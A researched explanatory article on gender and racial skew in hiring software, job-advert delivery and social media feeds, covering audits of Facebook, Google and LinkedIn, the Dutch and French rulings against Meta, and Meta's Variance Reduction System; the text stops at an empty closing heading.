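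Lawsuits can force companies to hand over records, but the largest American case over hiring software is unlikely to produce much evidence about women. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its products. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The judge ruled that federal anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday as if it were an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

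*Mobley v. Workday* is now mainly about age discrimination. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and in June 2026 the judge was still considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

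## Who is shown a job advert, and the rulings that followed

Hiring records leave out people who never applied, and some of those people never saw the advert. Since 2015, researchers have repeatedly found that Google or Facebook showed particular job adverts mostly to men or mostly to women, including when the advertiser had asked to reach both. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France decided that Facebook's delivery of job adverts indirectly discriminates by gender. Facebook's owner, Meta, runs a system in the United States that adjusts who sees such adverts. In the first independent test, the system reduced racial skew in adverts labelled as housing but had much less effect on one labelled as a job advert.

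### Simulated job seekers on Google

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) describes an experiment with 1,000 simulated users, half of them randomly set to "male" and half to "female" on Google's ad settings page. Every user visited the same job-search websites and then a news site, where software recorded the adverts that Google showed. An advert for a coaching service that promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women.

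Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size, and the two groups differed only in the gender setting, so the setting must have caused it. The researchers could not see how. The coaching company might have asked Google to target men, which advertisers could do at the time. Google's software might have predicted that men would click more often, or other advertisers might have outbid the company to reach women.

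The simulated users also had almost no browsing history. Google has far more data about a real woman, which could make her stated gender matter less or provide other clues to her gender.

### A neutral advert in 191 countries

In *Algorithmic bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker describe a Facebook advert they placed for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to both women and men in 191 countries, but it reached over 20% more men than women, so women made up about 45% of the people who saw it. Because they placed the advert themselves, they could rule out a biased advertiser.

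Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the gap was caused by competition from other advertisers, who pay more to reach women, especially younger women. A lack of interest among women does not explain it, since women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it. The gap also did not follow differences between countries in women's position at work.

Their data on advertising prices support that explanation, but the researchers tested only one advert, so they couldn't tell whether its subject also mattered. If Facebook had classed science careers as a male interest, that would have lowered women's share too. To find out, the researchers would have had to run adverts on other subjects for the same audience and compare the results.

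### Same audience, different adverts

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran Facebook adverts with different content at the same time, with the same target audience, bid and budget. The adverts all faced the same competition for women's views, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the adverts themselves.

A campaign's budget affected who saw its adverts, but the content mattered much more. Campaigns with very small daily budgets reached audiences that were more than 55% men, while larger budgets brought the figure below 45%. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% women.

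The researchers found that delivery could be skewed from the start of an advert's run, before many people had reacted to it. If Facebook had learned these differences by showing each advert to a mixed group and then following the clicks, the skew should have started near zero and grown.

The researchers then tested whether Facebook's software was classifying the pictures. They made some images almost completely transparent, so that a person would see a blank space but a computer could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these adverts to much the same audiences as the versions with visible pictures. Users could not have been reacting to images they couldn't see, so automatic classification was the likely cause.

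Facebook could still argue that its platform was showing each advert to the people best qualified for the job. Lumber work and supermarket work call for different experience, and more men than women in the audience may have worked in forestry.

### Jobs with the same requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose staff had different gender mixes. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, the pizza chain, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, a grocery delivery company with a much larger share of women. The researchers ran this pair, along with pairs for software engineers and for sales associates, on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

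Facebook delivered the Domino's driver advert to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart driver advert, and the difference was statistically significant. The two adverts should have reached similar audiences if the platforms had selected people by qualification alone. LinkedIn's delivery of the same pair showed no gender skew.

Comparing two adverts also helps because an outsider doesn't know how many women and men were online that day. This makes a single advert whose viewers were 46% women hard to interpret. If a second advert reaches 54% women in the same audience at the same time, the mix of people online doesn't explain the difference. A test with few views can still miss a real difference, so the LinkedIn result doesn't prove that the platform treats women and men alike.

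Men and women may differ in their interest in two jobs even when the requirements are similar. Women might have clicked on Instacart's adverts more often in the past, perhaps because more of them used the service, and Facebook might have predicted correctly that they would do so again. Even so, Facebook's delivery was skewed in the same direction as the companies' existing workforces. Delivering adverts this way can help keep a company male-dominated, because fewer women find out that it is hiring.

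More recent audits have focused on remedies. For example, Corpus and Koenecke ran separate Google ad campaigns for women and men to test whether equal spending would produce equal views.

### Global Witness's tests in six countries

Global Witness, a London-based campaign group, ran simpler tests that became the basis for complaints to regulators. In 2021 it posted real job adverts in the United Kingdom and let Facebook choose who saw them. It later ran adverts in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa.

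Global Witness posted nine gender-neutral adverts in the Netherlands between 22 March and 23 April 2023, linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. The group's *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the only targeting restriction was to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Global Witness chose a campaign objective that directs adverts to the users most likely to click through to a website.

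The table combines figures from the UK test, a 2023 press release that the news site Ekklesia republished, Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, and Duffy and Dotto's *EU: CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta* (2023). For most adverts, these sources give only one gender's share, so the table shows the remainder as the other gender's share.

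| Country | Job advertised | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2021) | Mechanic | 4% | 96% |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Nursery nurse | 95% | 5% |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Pilot | 25% | 75% |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Psychologist | 77% | 23% |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% | 3% |
| Netherlands | Mechanic | 4% | 96% |
| Netherlands | Chef | 21% | 79% |
| France | Psychologist | 88% | 12% |
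| France | Pilot | 25% | 75% |
| India | Psychologist | 39% | 61% |
| South Africa | Pilot | 45% | 55% |
| All six countries | Mechanic | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| All six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% | 21.4% |

The averages include Ireland, but Global Witness offered the full Irish results only on request. The group also ran adverts in Indonesia, where Facebook could not identify the gender of many viewers.

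The Indian psychologist advert may not be an exception to the usual pattern, although Duffy and Dotto describe it as one because most of the people who saw it were men. Men far outnumber women on Facebook in India. If women made up a quarter of the possible audience but 39% of the people who saw the advert, Facebook showed it disproportionately to women, as it did elsewhere.

In the Netherlands, the same platform showed one advert to an audience that was 97% women and another to an audience that was 96% men, though Global Witness had specified the same audience for both. No plausible mix of users could explain both results. However, Global Witness did not match the jobs by their requirements, so its tests cannot separate gender from experience or interest the way the Domino's and Instacart comparison partly did.

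The figures don't establish that Facebook's algorithm is "not just replicating, but exacerbating" existing biases, which is Global Witness's stated concern. If 96% of Dutch mechanics were men, a 96% male audience for a mechanic's job advert would match the workforce. Testing for exaggeration would require comparing each advert's audience with the people already doing the job, or with those looking for such work.

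It is also unclear how many people missed out on a job. The Dutch adverts linked to vacancies on Indeed, where a woman who wanted to be a mechanic could find them by searching. The loss would be greatest for people who weren't searching but might have applied if an advert had appeared in their feed.

In its UK investigation, Global Witness also tested whether an employer could deliberately discriminate. Facebook approved job adverts that excluded women, and others that excluded people over 55, after asking the group to confirm that it complied with the platform's non-discrimination policy. The group withdrew the adverts before anyone saw them. Facebook said it tried to show people the adverts that would interest them most, and was considering extending its US limits on targeting to other regions.

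The group complained to the British equality and data protection regulators, which were still investigating in June 2023. On 12 June 2023 it joined women's rights organisations in complaining to the equality bodies and data protection authorities of the Netherlands and France.

### The Dutch opinion

Global Witness brought the Dutch complaint with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in Opinion 2025-17 that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch users.

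The Institute first had to decide whether equality law applied to a platform that was not hiring anyone. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Under the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, showing job adverts to users counts as a service. Providers of that service must not discriminate by gender, so Meta had a legal duty separate from any duty on the employers who bought the adverts.

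The complainants had to present facts that created a presumption of discrimination, and the Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests did so. Meta then had to refute the presumption, and the Institute decided that Meta had not done so.

This division of the burden of proof mattered because the complainants had no access to Facebook's software. They could show that women and men saw different adverts, but they could not identify the cause, which an American disparate-impact claim would have required. Under the Dutch approach, Facebook had to explain the difference because it held the data.

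Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 article by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Outside the proceedings, Meta had responded to the complaints by pointing out that it did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. Global Witness, however, had tested Facebook's own selection of viewers, which a rule for advertisers does not address.

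The Institute said Meta had also acknowledged "that the gender data point can be part of the algorithm", as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta had said it also used age, interests and location. The Institute found that Meta had not refuted that using gender could promote stereotyping. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* attributes this risk to the algorithm learning from users' clicks.

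The finding of indirect discrimination is a little surprising because Facebook's software uses gender as an input, whereas indirect discrimination normally involves a rule that looks neutral. If the software lowers a woman's chance of seeing an advert partly because her profile says she is a woman, this is arguably direct discrimination, which European law allows companies to justify in far fewer circumstances. The complainants had asked the Institute to consider indirect discrimination, and it could find in their favour without considering direct discrimination as well.

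According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping, investigate how much occurs and take measures to neutralise it. Bannor says that this was the first time an equality body had confirmed that a large technology company has such a duty. The Institute did not find age discrimination, which the complainants had also alleged because Facebook showed some adverts more to certain age groups.

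The opinion is not legally binding, but Dotto reports that a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told Dotto that the opinion could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change particular algorithms. Meta declined to comment on the opinion.

### The French decision and Meta's response

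Global Witness and the women's rights foundation Fondation des Femmes brought the parallel French complaint to the Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog. In a decision dated 10 October 2025, the watchdog found that Facebook's system treats users differently based on gender and that this is indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Two national bodies had now reached the same conclusion about the system, but both cases drew on Global Witness's tests, so the second decision adds more legal weight than new evidence.

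The Defender gave Meta three months to correct the problem. The Defender can recommend changes and publicise a company's refusal to make them, but it cannot fine the company. Meta publicly rejected the decision on 4 November.

Three months from the date of the decision would have fallen in January 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's account, published nine months later, mentions no change to the algorithm in response to either ruling. Before Global Witness filed the complaints, Meta had extended its limits on advertisers' targeting to more than 40 European countries and territories, including the Netherlands and France. Those limits were in place when Facebook showed job adverts to audiences that were almost entirely women or almost entirely men.

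### What Meta agreed to in the United States

Meta's American settlements began with discrimination by advertisers. In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users from seeing job or housing adverts by traits such as gender and race. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the feature, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021).

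The change was part of a 2019 settlement of five lawsuits by civil rights organisations and others. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. It also set a minimum radius for location targeting (25 kilometres, according to Duffy and Dotto) to make it harder to single out one neighbourhood.

Removing gender from one of Facebook's own tools did not solve the problem either. The tool let advertisers upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and find similar users. After the settlement, Facebook offered a version without gender for jobs, housing and credit. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues audited that version and still found demographic bias, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) recount in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. A mostly male list can still produce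 a mostly male audience because the tool can use other information as a proxy for gender.

The US housing department then accused Facebook of skewing the delivery of housing adverts even when advertisers had not excluded anyone. The Justice Department took the matter to court, and in 2022 Meta settled by agreeing to build the Variance Reduction System. The settlement covered only US housing adverts, but Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts.

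In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit for women truck drivers, filed a charge against Meta with the EEOC. Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), a press release from the group's lawyers, says Meta routinely discriminates against women and older people when deciding who receives job adverts. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and filings in such cases are not public.

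#### How the system changes who sees an advert

VRS works by changing bids in Facebook's advert auction. Facebook gives each competing advert a total value:

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{predicted response}+\text{quality score}$$

Suppose an advert for mechanics has a bid of $10 per click, and Facebook predicts a 1% chance that a woman will click on it. With a quality score of 2 cents, its total value is 12 cents, and it loses to an advert worth 14 cents. If women have seen too few mechanic adverts so far, VRS can multiply the bid by, say, 1.5. The total value rises to 17 cents, and the mechanic advert wins. VRS can also lower bids for people in a group that has received too many views.

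The part of the system that adjusts the bids predicts whether a higher or lower bid would bring the advert's audience closer to the target. It bases this prediction on a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the audience, and does not receive the individual user's gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the effect is the same as using gender directly.

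"Variance" here means a form of skew. If $e_w$ and $e_m$ are the target shares of views for women and men, and $d_w$ and $d_m$ are the actual shares, the variance for gender is

$$V=\frac{1}{2}\left(|e_w-d_w|+|e_m-d_m|\right)$$

With a target of 50% women, an advert like the Dutch one for receptionists, where 97% of the people shown it were women, would have a variance of 0.47, or 47 percentage points. Meta bases the target on how many adverts of any kind each group in the audience saw over the previous 30 days, so it isn't always 50%. If an audience has equal numbers of women and men but women saw 60% of those adverts, the target is 60% women.

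The settlement required that, among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% have a gender variance of no more than 10% and 84.5% have a variance of no more than 5%. An outside reviewer, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked compliance using figures Meta supplied. The reviewer could not inspect Meta's internal data and did not run test adverts.

#### Ways to meet the target without helping anyone

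Imana and colleagues found several weaknesses in the settlement's terms. For example, the settlement counts views instead of people, so a platform could get a perfect score by showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman.

The settlement's targets also count every advert equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Meta could therefore meet them with small adverts and leave the largest ones skewed. The researchers estimated the possible effect using a sample of about 33,000 American political adverts with 1.3 billion views in total. The settlement allowed 19% of adverts to miss the 10% target for race, and the largest 19% in the sample accounted for 78.9% of all views. For gender, it allowed 8.3% of adverts to miss the target. Nobody has shown that Meta leaves out the large adverts.

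A platform can give men and women equal shares of a job advert's audience without showing it to more people from the group that had fewer views. If an advert reaches 800 men and 400 women, the platform can remove the gap by showing it to 400 fewer men and no more women.

#### The test of the system

Imana and colleagues then tested VRS itself by running the same adverts with and without it. Advertisers cannot turn VRS on or off, but Facebook appears to apply it automatically to any advert they label as housing. The researchers could not leave the label off a real housing advert without breaking Facebook's rules, so they used six adverts for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance, and labelled one copy of each as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

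They carried out 36 such comparisons, half for gender and half for race. Without VRS, the variance was above 10% in all 18 race comparisons; with it, the variance was below 10% in every one. For gender, however, the variance was already under 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 comparisons, so the system had little skew to remove. The test therefore doesn't show whether VRS can correct an audience as skewed as the one Ali and colleagues found for lumber jobs, which was 90% men.

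Adverts with VRS also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it.

#### The same advert with a job label

A smaller experiment in the same study produced the result most relevant to hiring. The researchers labelled different copies of the hair-product advert, which they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women, as housing, employment or credit adverts. They then measured the share of views that went to Black users.

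| Label on the advert | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The housing label brought the share close to 42%, the researchers' estimate of the target. The employment and credit labels made only a small difference, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta says it uses the same system for all three categories, but it is not legally required to meet the housing targets for employment and credit adverts, and it has not published the targets it uses for them.

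The experiment gives reason for concern about job adverts in the United States, but it did not measure gender skew in them. It used one advert, which was not for a job, and measured race. Repeating the 2021 driver comparison with the employment label, and counting the women and men shown each advert, would better test whether Meta's remedy helps women see vacancies.

Meta changed how its algorithm delivers these adverts in the United States, but not in Europe. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told Dotto it was "outrageous" that the company had not made the same changes globally. The Dutch duty to take neutralising measures could in principle lead Meta to introduce VRS in the Netherlands, along with its higher costs.

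Those costs may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign with VRS did. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, but the result suggests that Meta could reduce skew without showing adverts to fewer people. Meta would have to split the budget itself, because its rules bar employers from targeting job adverts by gender.

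## Social media feeds and gender

Platforms also choose who sees unpaid posts. In late 2025, dozens of women reported that LinkedIn showed their posts to far more people after they set their profiles to male. LinkedIn says that gender does not affect reach. The women's tests can't settle the dispute, because too many other things changed at the same time. However, LinkedIn's engineers have described a model that takes each author's name as input, and names often indicate gender. In two 2024 studies of what feeds show boys and young men, TikTok and YouTube soon recommended misogynist videos, but neither study included girls' accounts for comparison.

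### The same post from four accounts

The LinkedIn tests grew out of a comparison by two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, in the summer of 2025. According to Rosseinsky, in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, they asked two men, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, to post the same content as they did at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Davis (2025) reports in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* that Gallop's post reached 801 people, while one of the men's reached 10,408. That was more than his follower count, so LinkedIn must have shown his post to non-followers too.

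The posts had the same wording and timing, so neither can explain the gap, but the accounts differed in more than gender. Gallop has used LinkedIn for 20 years, and many of her followers may no longer visit often. Her reach had already fallen sharply that year, which was why she ran the test.

Identical posts can get very different exposure even when nobody is testing for gender. For *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) collected the top 50 posts from public feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network, about every ten minutes. They found 64,853 sets of posts that had identical text, different authors and similar ages. In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was missing. Newcomers to a feed usually lost to authors whose posts had appeared there before, even when the newcomers had more followers. Wang and Singhal did not look at gender, and Bluesky's feeds work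 differently from LinkedIn's, but their results show why a comparison of four posts is weak evidence.

### Women who switched to male

By November many more women were testing LinkedIn, often under the hashtag #WearthePants. Most changed something on their own profile and compared their figures before and after. They usually reported impressions, the number of times LinkedIn displayed their posts, or reach, the number of people who saw them. The table draws on *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Davis, Rosseinsky and Hinchliffe, 2025), AFP's *Women don fake mustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* (2025) and Sifted's *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (2025).

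| User | Reported change to the profile | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender setting, headline and description; also rewrote old posts | Up about 400% in a week |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Up 818% |
| Jo Dalton | Pronouns | Up 244% |
| Marilynn Joyner | Gender setting | Up 238% within a day |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | Up 220% |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting, with the same name, pronouns and photo | Up 914% in two weeks |
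| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | More than doubled over about three months |
| Cass Cooper | Presented as a Black man | Fell |

Reports of the same test don't always agree. Rosseinsky says Cornish's figure rose 399%, to about five times its earlier level, but Telford, in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, says her impressions quadrupled. Cooper, who is Black, expected that white women's results would not apply to everyone. Telford reports that Cooper's reach dropped drastically when she presented herself as a white man, and dropped further when she then presented herself as a Black man. Hinchliffe and Rosseinsky mention only the change to a Black man. If Telford is right, Cooper's experience doesn't fit a simple preference for white men either.

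Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found both women and men who had seen no meaningful change. Sifted reports that some men who changed their listed gender to female lost reach, while others saw little or no difference.

The extra attention may have brought in more readers. Taylor, a journalist, told AFP that during her week as a "man", unique visitors to her newsletter rose by 161% and new weekly subscriptions through LinkedIn rose by 86%.

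### Other reasons for the rises

Cornish changed more than the other testers did. She used ChatGPT to make her profile sound more masculine, replacing terms such as "communicator" with language about "driving ethical growth", and rewrote posts that had done badly. Her result therefore can't separate the effect of being listed as male from the effect of the new wording. The same problem affects the test by a woman whom Davis calls Michelle. Her impressions rose by 200% in a week as "Michael", but she had also written in a simpler, more direct style. Michelle concluded that LinkedIn undervalued a style associated with women. That would be indirect bias, but her test can't confirm it because she also changed her name and gender setting.

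The trend itself attracted attention. A woman's post announcing that she is now "Simon", with a moustache, is likely to get more comments than usual. One participant quoted in TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap* admitted that such posts were clickbait, but said her older posts were also doing better. That could be because people who saw the new post went on to look at her profile. Some participants were also posting for the first time in a long while, and Brandeis Marshall, a data ethics consultant, suggested to Davis that LinkedIn may have rewarded them for returning.

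LinkedIn was changing its ranking system during the same months. In August 2025 its vice president of engineering, Tim Jurka, wrote that the company had recently begun using LLMs to help choose posts. Users of both genders reported large shifts. One man told Davis that his engagement had fallen by about half, and another that his reach had more than doubled. Comparing one person's posts from two different weeks could reflect some of these changes.

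Reach also varies a lot for no obvious reason. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* describes two posts by the same person. The first got 28,873 impressions and 343 reactions, comments and reposts. The second got 181,026 impressions, over six times as many, but only 251 reactions, comments and reposts. If that person had changed their gender setting between the two posts, the change would have seemed to increase impressions by more than 500%.

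With so much variation, selective reporting could produce a long list of success stories. In a hypothetical example, a user gets more than 2.2 times her typical reach in about one week in six, and less than 45% of it in another one in six. If 1,000 women changed their gender setting and it had no effect, about 140 would still see a rise at least as large as Joyner's 238%, and about 140 others would see a fall of 70% or more. The women whose reach rose would have a striking story to post, and journalists would be more likely to hear from them. Many participants also started the test because their reach had slumped, and a recovery was more likely after an unusually bad week than after a typical one.

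None of these explanations fits every case. Ayling changed her setting in the summer, before the trend, then forgot about it and kept writing as before, so neither novelty nor a new style can explain her rise. But she looked up her figures only after other women had reported theirs, and the ranking system or her audience could have changed in those three months. She called the test "in no way scientific" but thought the pattern deserved investigation.

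A later test was also inconclusive. *Manning Up On LinkedIn* (2026), published by the property news site Inman, describes its writer's similar profile change and reports that there was not enough data to tell whether it worked.

### LinkedIn's reply and what its model reads

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, responded in a November 2025 blog post that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender as a signal to determine a post's visibility. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes her as saying that LinkedIn staff had tested some of the users' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced distribution. A spokesperson told AFP that changing the gender setting does not affect a user's visibility in search results or the feed. The company gave the press no figures from its checks.

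If this is accurate, the gender setting did not cause the rises that Taylor, Ranger and Ayling reported. Other users could not have caused them by responding more warmly to a man either, because the setting is in the profile's section for personal demographic information and these women otherwise presented themselves as before.

The denial is less informative about women who changed their names, pronouns or job descriptions. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues at LinkedIn (2025) explain how an LLM helps select posts from people a user doesn't follow. The model turns each post and each user into an embedding. It then finds the 2,000 posts, out of hundreds of millions, whose embeddings best match the user's, and passes them to another model for ranking. The model's input text for each post includes the author's name,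 headline, company, industry and job title.

A change from "Nicole" to "Nick" therefore changes the model's input, even if LinkedIn never gives it a gender field. The engineers trained the model on users' past reactions, so if users had reacted more to posts by men, the model could have learned to treat a man's name as a reason to select a post. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, which matched CVs to job descriptions in a similar way, favoured men's names more often than women's. But LinkedIn trained its model for a different task, and Ramanujam and colleagues do not report whether swapping an author's name changes which posts it selects.

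LinkedIn may have changed the inputs since then. In March 2026 the company described a rebuilt feed. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) lists the post author's headline, company and industry among the inputs, but not the author's name. LinkedIn said it excluded demographic attributes from ranking and audited its models to check that posts by different creators compete equally.

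Headlines and job titles can still act as proxies for gender. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a newer model that summarises each user's profile and estimates how well a post matches their topic, job title, industry, seniority and other professional details. A post about midwifery would match fewer profiles than one about software, whoever wrote it. This could reduce women's average reach without any rule about gender. But it can't explain why Gallop's post performed so differently from identical posts by Lawton and McGinnis, unless the model also used information about the authors.

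#### What LinkedIn means by equal treatment

LinkedIn's checks may also measure something different from what its critics have in mind. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) define equal treatment for people who post in the feed as predictive parity. Among posts that the model gives the same score, those by women and men should get the same response:

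$$P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=s,\ \text{woman})=P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=s,\ \text{man})$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if a viewer responds to the post, and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's score. Suppose viewers respond to 4% of posts by men and 3% of equally good posts by women, because some viewers take men more seriously. A model that predicts this correctly gives the men's posts higher scores, so the feed shows them to more people. The model satisfies predictive parity, because its scores are accurate for both groups.

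Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may only preserve the status quo, and call it a conscious choice. They leave making outcomes more equal to separate changes in the product. For example, LinkedIn could use 5% of sessions to show people the model may have underrated for lack of data, and learn from the results.

The standard can still detect some bias against women. When the team checked "People Also Viewed", which suggests other profiles to visit, it found that women got better results than men with the same score, so the model had been underrating women. The team looked for a correction that did not use gender, but chose one that did.

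Visibility gaps can also have causes outside the ranking system. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, a 2025 study, examined how easily people could find German professors through search and retrieval systems. It found no overt discrimination, but it did find subtle differences between women and men. Outdated publication lists, common names and different levels of online activity probably contributed to these differences.

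### A trial that could settle the matter

LinkedIn could test the effect of names without changing anyone's profile. It could copy 100,000 real posts, give each copy a first name of the other gender, and have the model score both versions for the same viewers. Nobody would see the copies, so any difference in scores would come from the model. The company could repeat the test with pronouns and rewritten headlines to measure the effect of each separately.

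Outsiders could test the gender setting with volunteers, for example 400 women over eight weeks. Each woman would set her gender to male in four randomly chosen weeks and to female in the other four, keeping her name, photo and headline the same. She would write and schedule all her posts in advance and not mention the trial. Random timing would spread changes in the ranking system across both settings, and scheduling would rule out changes in tone or bursts of posting. The organisers would have to state beforehand how they would analyse the data and publish everyone's results, including those of women whose reach fell.

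If reach varied as much as in the invented example above, this trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 8%. Twenty women would be enough to detect a rise of 50%, so an effect anywhere near the size participants reported should be easy to find.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. First, men could switch their gender setting to female on the same schedule. If women gained reach after switching and men lost it, the gender setting would be the likely cause, but if both gained, LinkedIn might be rewarding any change to a profile. Second, another group of women could use a man's name and photo. This would measure the combined effect of the model and viewers' own preferences, which the scoring test could then help separate.

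Neither experiment would show whether women in general get less reach than men. Answering that question would require records of real posts. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which outside researchers analysed 70 million events from LinkedIn's feed without seeing individual records. They sent their code to LinkedIn, which ran it and returned totals with a little random noise added to protect users. The study compared industries, not women and men, but researchers could use the same method to compare reach by gender among authors with similar jobs, followers and posting habits.

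Academics have also examined LinkedIn from outside. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected results from the tool that recruiters use to find candidates, and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. Their audit didn't cover the feed, and an outsider can't collect everyone's feed in the same way.

### Earlier tests of Instagram and image classifiers

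Concern about whose posts get attention is older than the LinkedIn dispute. In *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018), Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau of Columbia University used Instagram data and a mathematical model to study suggestions of whom to follow. People tend to connect with others of their own gender, and suggestions often come from the contacts of a user's contacts. The researchers showed that under these conditions, common suggestion algorithms can leave women even less represented among the most popular accounts than if the network grew without suggestions.

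In this way, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose 60% of users follow a man's account and 40% follow a woman's. If a platform suggests whichever account more of a user's 25 contacts follow, it will suggest the man's about 90% of the time.

*Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to ‘male’*, published by Women's Agenda, cites the study as finding that new users were far more likely to have men suggested to them. The researchers analysed general types of algorithm and could not inspect the one Instagram used, although the article's wording makes it sound as if they tested Instagram's own suggestions.

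The campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested Instagram's feed more directly in *Undress or fail* (2020). Twenty-six volunteers followed professional content creators and installed a browser add-on that recorded which posts appeared at the top of their feeds. Pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, or of bare-chested men, appeared in 21% of the creators' posts but in 30% of the posts the volunteers saw. Posts showing a woman in a bikini or underwear were 54% more likely to appear in a feed, while posts showing a bare-chested man were 28% more likely. Creators who wanted an audience therefore had a reason to post such pictures, and women had a stronger reason than men.

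Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed and said it ranked posts by the interests each user had shown, not by whether they contained swimwear. The volunteers may have lingered on such pictures, and 26 people are too few to represent Instagram's users. But the company's reply doesn't rule out the result, since ranking by predicted interest could still favour revealing pictures if users tend to respond to them.

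Other software may hide pictures of women because it rates them as too revealing. For a *Guardian* investigation in 2023, the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested image classifiers from large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Platforms can use such tools to find sexual content and limit its reach. The classifiers often rated pictures of women as more suggestive than comparable pictures of men. When Mauro photographed himself bare-chested, Microsoft's tool gave the picture a raciness score of 22%, which rose to 97% when he put on a bra.

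The journalists also posted two pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. One showed two women in underwear, which Microsoft's classifier had scored at 96%, and the other showed two men in underwear, which it had scored at 14%. After an hour, the women's picture had eight views and the men's had 655. However, this was a single pair of posts, and the journalists could not see whether LinkedIn had used that classifier or limited the women's post at all. The scores are stronger evidence than the view counts because anyone with access to the tool could submit the same pictures and compare the results.

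### What boys and young men are shown

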